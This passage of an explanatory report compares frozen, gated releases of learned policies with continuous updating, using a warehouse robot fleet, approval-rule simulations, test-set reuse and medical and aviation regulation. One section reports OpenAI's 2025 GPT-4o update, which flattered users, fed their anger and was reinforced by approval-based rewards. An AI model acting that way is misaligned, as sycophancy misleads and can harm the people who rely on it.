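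To use separate data, the warehouse operator would approve the candidate first and then compute its bound from perhaps 100 further supervised episodes, which take one more day to collect. The operator would have to accept whatever bound resulted, because rejecting candidates with high bounds would bring back the selection effect.

### When each version has to match only the last

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved only locked medical algorithms, proposed letting companies deploy updates under a pre-approved procedure. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what such a procedure should require. They were concerned about what drug researchers call bio-creep. A trial may accept a new drug that is not much worse than an existing one, so if each drug is compared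 only with the one before it, many small losses can add up to a large one.

They simulated a developer who submits a new diagnostic model at every time step. Each model has a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is acceptable if neither score is more than 0.05 below that of the reference model and at least one is higher. The simulations compared six approval rules:

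- Fixed keeps the first model.
- Blind approves every update.
- Baseline compares each update with the first model.
- Reset compares each update with the most recently approved model.
- BAC, short for "bad approval count", compares each update with every model approved so far and limits the number of bad approvals.
- BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons but allows more errors when the models keep improving.

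BAC treats an approval as bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any previously approved model, so small losses can't accumulate unnoticed. It compares a candidate with the earlier models from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, all comparisons for one candidate can use the same error rate without a correction for multiple comparisons. The error rates for all candidates in a window of 15 time steps add up to at most 0.2, which also limits the expected number of bad approvals in the window. When a test leaves the window, its error rate no longer counts toward the 0.2 limit, so later tests can use that share.

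BABR also identifies benchmarks, which are approved models that prove at least as good as the previous benchmark on both scores and better on at least one. Each new benchmark increases the error budget, but ordinary approvals don't, because a developer could collect any number of them by alternating between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other.

Feng and colleagues ran each of five simulations 50 times. The table covers four of them and lists specificity first, then sensitivity. The first two results columns show the final model, and the last two show the average over the whole run.

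| Approval rule | Steady decline (final) | Alternating quality (final) | Growing training data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.697 / 0.697 | 0.688 / 0.574 | 0.682 / 0.682 |
| Blind | not reported | 0.712 / 0.711 | 0.928 / 0.922 | 0.790 / 0.790 |
| Baseline | 0.778 / 0.779 | 0.749 / 0.749 | 0.884 / 0.845 | 0.778 / 0.779 |
| Reset | 0.719 / 0.715 | 0.801 / 0.801 | 0.879 / 0.840 | 0.770 / 0.771 |
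| BAC | 0.781 / 0.778 | 0.799 / 0.799 | 0.858 / 0.825 | 0.753 / 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.782 / 0.777 | 0.799 / 0.799 | 0.858 / 0.825 | 0.757 / 0.757 |

In the steady decline, each update lowered one score by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, and the score that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two consecutive updates lowered both scores by 0.0125. Reset approved about nine updates and lost around seven percentage points on both scores. BAC and BABR approved about one update each and lost about one point.

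In the alternating scenario, the models improved for 15 steps, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. Baseline did badly because the first model soon became so easy to beat that even a model clearly worse than the one before it passed. Reset did slightly better than BAC and BABR.

The last two columns show that caution can slow improvement. With growing training data, every rule except Fixed ended with both scores above 0.95, but BAC and BABR took longer to get there, which lowered their averages. The delay also lowered their averages when each proposed model was four points better than the current one on both scores.

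The fifth simulation added changes over time, so the scores of the current and proposed models rose and fell. Each proposed model was worse than the current one on average. While the scores moved together, BAC kept bad approvals well below its limit. When they rose and fell at different times, worse models at times looked better, and BAC approved some of them. Both scores ended at about 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the model that was never updated. BABR did about as badly. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) therefore studies approval rules that control errors under drift.

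Feng and colleagues admit that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without large losses in performance. With an unlimited window, BAC would use up its error budget and never recover it. They suggest that experts could examine the model thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic rule could handle the updates in between.

The steady decline was built into the simulation, so the result shows that creep can happen but not how common it is. The warehouse's fixed 1% limit gives it some protection, but the violation rate could still rise from 0.1% to 0.5% over several releases. Nothing would stop measures without a fixed limit, such as the share of crates that need a second attempt, from getting worse. For those measures, engineers could compare each candidate with both the first release and the best one so far.

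Requiring each version to beat the last helps, but performance can still decline. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, for example, a worse candidate can replace the current policy if the current policy's estimated performance is too low by chance.

China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, requires a company to submit a model for review if retraining on new data causes a statistically significant change in performance from the last registered version, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Otherwise, the company can manage the change itself. Comparing each update with the registered version should limit how far performance drifts between registrations, provided the company tests on enough data. With a small test set, even a real decline may not be statistically significant.

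### How a test set wears out

The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a joint project with Feng's group and says that collecting new data for every update may be impractical, especially when updates are minor or frequent. The project therefore also studies how to reuse a single test set.

Reusing a test set is risky because the developer learns something about it from each result, even if the result is only a pass or a fail. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who starts with the best possible model and tries 50 changes on the same 100 test cases. The developer adjusts one irrelevant coefficient at a time and keeps moving it in any direction that passes. With a 10% error rate per test and no correction for reuse, the procedure approved at least one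 worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, the approvals implied that the model's AUC, the ranking measure used in the loan study, had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

Reusing test data can be valid if developers learn only whether each update passed and the error budget covers every possible history of results. With 15 updates there are 32,767 possible tests, so dividing the budget equally leaves very little for each one. When an update passes, Feng, Pennello and colleagues reassign its share to later tests. This is valid because the budget limits the chance of making at least one error. A correct approval isn't an error, and after a wrong approval, later errors don't change the fact that at least one has occurred.

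In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 updates, equal division approved 2 updates on average and recycling approved 4.5. Methods that also accounted for the similarity between successive models approved 5 to 5.5. The most effective one ended with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for equal division. The ranking was the same on intensive-care data, where the models predicted drops in blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

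Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how large a reusable test set has to be. To estimate accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability, their basic method needs the following numbers of labelled examples:

| Use of the test set | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| One model | 46,000 |
| 32 models, developers see no results | 63,000 |
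| 32 models, developers see each pass or fail | 157,000 |
| 32 models, a new test set for each | about 2 million |

If the tolerance is five points instead of one, about 6,300 examples are enough to test 32 models when developers see each result. After the planned number of tests, the system prompts for a new test set and releases the old one to the developers.

Engineers can test any later model on the same labelled medical image, but they can't replay the handling of an old crate with a new policy. In the warehouse, the wear from reusing tests therefore mainly affects simulated scenes and other tests that engineers can rerun with every candidate.

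Using one calibration set for all of a release's crates doesn't make the set less reliable, because engineers change nothing in response to the results. Balinsky and Balinsky (2025) add a margin in *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* to allow for a set that is unrepresentative by chance. With 5,000 calibration images, a margin of 0.02 on the average score gave about 98% confidence that coverage was at least 80%.

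Reuse becomes a problem again if engineers refit the predictor on old calibration episodes and then calibrate on them too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, prove how little such data may be worth. They study a series of linked decisions about one case, such as stock levels along a supply chain, and not successive releases, but the refitting problem is similar. With u reused cases, f new ones and a coverage target of β, a bound that is valid in the worst case needs a rank of at least

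u + ⌈(f + 1)β⌉.

With 50 reused cases, 100 new ones and a 90% target, the bound is the 141st smallest of the 150 scores. In the worst case, the refitted predictor gives the 50 reused cases the lowest scores, so the bound is the 91st smallest new score, the same as without reuse. With no new cases, only an infinite bound is valid in the worst case. As a compromise, Yang and colleagues use one new calibration set for several decisions and replace it only after the next refit.

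### A fault that the tests did not measure

None of these corrections helps if a gate doesn't measure the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

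OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model update that turned out to be sycophantic went through automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on checks by experts and an A/B test with a small number of users before release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision.

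The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure in its A/B tests. A model trained to earn approval would probably do well on such a test, so a larger sample might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

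The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Keeping frozen versions made the rollback possible, but the faulty model had already been in use for several days.

OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also said it will block launches on expert judgement, even when the measured results look good. In the warehouse, relying on expert judgement would mean letting experienced staff reject a candidate that breaks no crates but, for example, keeps getting in people's way.

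### The same problems under continuous updating

Continuous updating avoids some of these problems because it has no approval step. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) notes that adaptive conformal inference needs no statistical assumption about the scores. The method's guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as versions accumulate. Its average also includes every miss by every version, so an operator can't improve that average by selecting lucky calibration sets.

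With continuous updates, more unsafe versions reach the fleet. If 80 of 100 updates are unsafe, 80% of the versions in use will be unsafe, compared with about 18% of releases with the gate. Each unsafe version may run for only a day, and a controller can slow the robots after violations. But the controller responds only to what it measures, and it doesn't compare today's policy with last month's. To detect a gradual decline in anything else, the operator would need a frozen version for comparison.

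A fault like GPT-4o's could also be harder to reverse under continuous updates. If the reward favours the wrong behaviour, each update can strengthen that behaviour a little, and no expert has a chance to object before the update is deployed. The operator could save a copy of the policy every day, but would have no test results to help work out which copies predate the fault.

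## Which deployments suit which regime

The choice between frozen releases and continuous updates depends largely on six properties of the deployment: whether harm can be undone, how many episodes arrive each day, how long outcomes take, how fast conditions drift, how strongly the policy affects its own data, and whether a safe fallback exists. These properties interact, so continuous updating may suit a deployment poorly even with many episodes a day if outcomes take weeks.

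### The deciding properties

The operator needs evidence about a policy version before running it unsupervised if a violation can injure someone, but a long-run average violation rate may be enough when a violation only means replacing a carton.

A long-run limit on violations also requires a safe fallback. A warehouse robot can leave a crate for a person to handle, but a ventilator or an aircraft in flight can't just stop. Under gated releases, the previous release can often serve as that fallback.

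Multiplying the episode rate by the outcome delay gives the number of episodes in flight, meaning those that run before the first outcome comes back. A continuously updated policy can do harm in all of them before it receives any correction. The warehouse has about 1,000 episodes in flight. If outcomes take a month, a clinic with 20 episodes a month has 20, and an assistant with a million interactions a day has 30 million.

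To check whether releases are frequent enough to handle drift, the operator can divide a release's margin below the limit by the rate of drift, then compare the result with the gate time plus the interval between releases. If a release starts at a 0.2% violation rate and drift adds 0.1 percentage points a day, it reaches the 1% limit after eight days. The warehouse's ten-day gate and two-week interval add up to 24 days, which is far too slow, so the operator has to shorten the schedule, restrict the robots or adjust something between releases.

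When a policy strongly affects its own data, longer-lived releases usually work better, as in the simulations of lazy deployment. The same feedback makes old episodes less useful for predicting how a new policy will perform, so small updates are harder to certify.

### Three cases

The table applies the earlier figures for a 1% limit to three deployments. The first two rows cover violations and use 95% confidence. The last two cover misses under adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.005. They assume that outcomes arrive immediately.

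| | Clinical policy, 20 episodes a month | Robot fleet, 500 a day (100 supervised) | Assistant, 1,000,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with 299 episodes, no violations allowed | 15 months | 3 days | 26 seconds |
| Gate with 773 episodes, three allowed | 3.2 years | 7.7 days | 67 seconds |
| Long-run miss rate within one point of target (19,900 episodes) | 83 years | 40 days | 29 minutes |
| Long-run miss rate at most one point above target (300 episodes) | 15 months | 14 hours | 26 seconds |

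**The clinical policy** has too little data for either regime. The 83-year figure somewhat overstates the disadvantage of continuous updating, because nearly all of that time is needed to guard against too few misses. Limiting an excess of misses takes 15 months, the same as the shorter gate. But if outcomes take a month to arrive, the 20 episodes still awaiting outcomes raise the possible excess from three misses to about 23 and lengthen the wait to nearly ten years.

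The gate's test can finish in 15 months only if the candidate treats every patient, which makes the test a supervised deployment. If the next candidate also takes 15 months, the release will be 30 months old when its successor arrives. By then, drift of 0.027 points a month would have taken it from 0.2% to the limit.

A clinic can accept a weaker guarantee. Three months without a violation are enough to show a rate below 5%, and a predicted bound with a 90% target needs only nine episodes, or about two weeks. Pooling data from fifteen similar hospitals would supply 300 episodes in a month, but the result would describe their average. A hospital with a 10% violation rate has a 12% chance of showing no violations in its 20 episodes. Because statistics alone can't yet justify removing the clinician, the sensible choice for a policy like this is a frozen version that advises a clinician, who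 approves each action.

**The robot fleet** lies between the two extremes. It can run a gate every week or two at a 1% limit, but not at 0.1%. Outcomes arrive slowly enough to make continuous updating risky, but the robots have a good fallback and most of the things they might damage can be replaced. Gated releases suit the fleet better, with some adjustment between releases to deal with drift. The operator could reasonably allow more learning when the robots handle ordinary cartons than when they handle medicine or work near people.

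**The assistant** can pass a gate quickly. A candidate that receives 1% of the traffic completes the required 299 interactions in 43 minutes. Correcting for a thousand candidates a year raises the requirement to 986 interactions, which would take 85 seconds to complete with all the traffic. Testing against a limit of one violation in a million takes about three days.

In practice the gate's sample should span a day or a week, because interactions from half a minute at night don't represent the working day. Deciding what to measure is harder, as OpenAI's sycophantic update showed.

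Both regimes therefore work less well when data are scarce. A high-volume service would usually have enough data to test each change before release, as Cursor does every five hours, so continuous updating suits fewer deployments than its guarantee suggests. Untested updates have a clear advantage only where conditions change faster than a representative test can run, or where each user needs a separate policy and supplies too few episodes to test it.

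### Medical devices

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A significant change normally requires a new submission. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan.

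*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the FDA's current, nonbinding guidance on such plans for AI devices. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely impact.

The December 2024 version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* covers changes that software makes automatically, which it also calls "continuous learning", as well as changes that need human review. Both kinds must follow a protocol with acceptance criteria set in advance. If a change fails those criteria, the manufacturer has departed from the plan and will probably need a new submission before installing it. The guidance therefore allows the testing of updates to be automated, but it doesn't offer a route for untested updates.

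The same text calls for test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. With a plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to file a submission for each change, but it still has to run the test episodes.

One of its rules also limits the gradual decline that can occur when each version only has to match the one before it. Most AI devices reach the US market by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on sale. If that older device has changed under a plan, the new device must match the version from before those changes. But a changed version that later obtains its own clearance can become the standard for comparison.

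Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. Of those plans, 83% reported a protocol for making changes, 74% reported a way of notifying users, and 72% had all four elements the researchers looked for. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. The cost of fresh test data could be one barrier. Since a plan may cover only manual changes, the share of devices authorised to make significant changes by themselves is at most 5.4% and probably lower.

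The UK is moving towards a similar system. In September 2026 a national commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published its recommendations. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new models would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation if they performed safely. Monitoring would continue throughout the device's working life. This approach suits clinical use well, because supervised treatment is the only realistic source of episodes.

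The commission also wants manufacturers to be able to get changes approved in advance. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes its view that models need "ongoing upkeep and timely updating", which the current rules don't easily allow. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but acceptance doesn't change the law. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that UK device regulations don't yet formally provide for change control plans, although the agency supports their use. The industry body ABHI complained in its evidence that the difference between locked and continuously learning systems "is not operationalised", meaning that a manufacturer can't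 tell from UK guidance what evidence each kind needs.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has two provisions on high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Article 15 requires providers to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to counter any such feedback loops. Under Article 43, a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

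Much like the American approach, the Act permits learning after sale, but a provider who wants to avoid reassessment has to specify in advance how the system and its performance may change. A provider would have difficulty meeting that condition for a policy with no limits on what it can learn from its data.

The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

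### Aviation

Aviation guidance is stricter. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 applies to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning. EASA said it would initially keep even frozen supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, out of components at the highest assurance levels, used for the most critical functions. It would allow unsupervised models, which learn without labels, only in components at a low assurance level.

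EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. Those terms describe what a model learns from, so they alone don't settle whether it may learn in flight. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA has yet to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

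EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. That section contains the requirement on feedback loops, but the Act's allowance for learning changes determined in advance is in a different section, so it doesn't automatically apply to aircraft.

EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This verification protects against a bad update much as a safe fallback does.

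### Where learning in use is accepted

Recommendation and advertising systems update often, some of them daily, because conditions change quickly and a bad choice does little harm. A user who dislikes a suggested song skips it, and the system records that outcome within seconds. The case for frequent updates is weaker when harm builds up without showing in the measured outcome, for example if a feed keeps people watching but makes them unhappy.

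Some digital-health trials also let algorithms learn from participants during the trial. In HeartSteps, an algorithm decided up to five times a day whether to send a suggestion to be more active, and updated itself every night. Oralytics, a trial of messages that encourage people to brush their teeth, updated its algorithm weekly.

These trials had good reasons not to gate each change. At five decisions a day, one participant would need 60 days to supply 299 decisions, which wouldn't be independent. An unnecessary message also does little harm, although many could lead people to ignore the app.

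In Oralytics, researchers kept the probability of sending a message between 20% and 80%, so the algorithm could neither stop messaging someone altogether nor message them every time. If the app failed to receive a new schedule, it could continue with an earlier one. The probability range also helps with later analysis, because any two permitted policies differ by at most a factor of four in the probability of a given choice, which keeps the weights for single decisions small. Over 140 decisions, two a day for ten weeks, the ratios could still multiply into enormous weights.

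This is evidence that learning after deployment can be acceptable when people carefully choose the possible actions beforehand. It provides little evidence about robots or medical devices whose worst action could cause serious injury.

### A frozen policy with an adjustable bound

An operator can freeze one part of a system and keep updating another. In the warehouse, the simplest way to do this is to freeze the policy and let adaptive conformal inference adjust the predicted damage bound. The robots carry a crate only if its bound is at most 50, the safety limit, and leave every other crate for a person. The program records a crate left for a person as an episode without a miss.

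Every violation by a robot is then also a miss. With a target of 1% and the earlier starting values, if outcomes were immediate, the number of violations would be at most three more than 1% of all crates, under any drift. Leaving a crate can only remove a violation that the robot would have caused, so the per-release guarantee also holds while conditions stay the same, provided the crates don't affect one another.

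Both limits refer to all crates, including those that people carry, so if the robots carry half the crates, their violation rate could be 2%. In the worst case, the two-day inspection delay could also add about 1,000 violations. The program also has to keep updating when people carry the crates. If it updated only after robot episodes, a bad run could push every bound to 100, and no robot would ever carry another crate.

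This combination suits deployments with moderate amounts of data, uneven drift and a fallback for each episode. Adjusting the robots' speed is more complicated because it changes their behaviour, so engineers would have to test the release at each permitted speed. Testing three speeds with 299 episodes each would take 897 episodes, or nine days of supervision.

### Learning within a certified range

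Here the policy itself learns, but only within limits engineers have already checked. One way to do this is conformal policy control, and another is to certify several releases and let a learner choose among them.

If the learner picks a release at random for each crate, regardless of the crate's characteristics, the fleet's violation rate is a weighted average of the releases' rates. That average stays below 1% if every release's rate does, so the learner can change the proportions daily without a new test. But if the choice depends on the crate, the fleet's rate can exceed 1% even if every release is approved.

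Suppose one crate in seven holds glass:

| | Glass | Other crates | All crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 5% | 0.3% | 0.97% |
| Release B | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.97% |
| A for glass, B for the rest | 5% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| B for glass, A for the rest | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Both releases meet the limit, but choosing between them by crate type can produce a rate from 0.3% to 1.7%. If A handles glass faster and the learner is rewarded for speed, the learner may well settle on the worst combination. Engineers can prevent this by certifying each release separately for every group the learner can distinguish, but that takes many more episodes.

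Learning within a range works best when episodes are short, the environment is stable and the learner has only a few well-understood choices. It also suits personalisation, since a range tested on many users can cover a policy that adapts to one of them, but evidence for the average user doesn't guarantee safety for an unusual one.

### Learning until an alarm

In the third combination, the policy learns continuously and the operator restores the last approved release when monitoring detects a problem. The warehouse could set the alarm at 15 violations in a day, a level that a policy at the 1% limit almost never reaches.

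If a bad update raised the violation rate to 5%, the first full day's outcomes would almost certainly trigger the alarm. But those outcomes would arrive two days late, after about 50 violations instead of the permitted ten. A rise to 2% is harder to catch because it would produce the 15 violations needed to trigger the alarm on only about one day in twelve. The fleet would typically cause about 60 extra violations before the alarm. Counting violations over a week as well as a day would detect such a rise sooner.

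An assistant whose outcomes arrive within a minute would have about 700 interactions awaiting outcomes at once. At a 5% violation rate, roughly 35 violations would occur before the first outcomes arrive. Quick outcomes make this combination much safer, as long as the alarm measures the relevant harm and each violation is reversible.

The last release also has to remain fit for use, and new conditions can make it unsafe. To check this, a fleet could keep running it on a random 5% of crates, or 25 a day. That would reveal a large decline within days, but ruling out a violation rate above 1% would take 299 crates without a violation, or 12 days plus the inspection delay.
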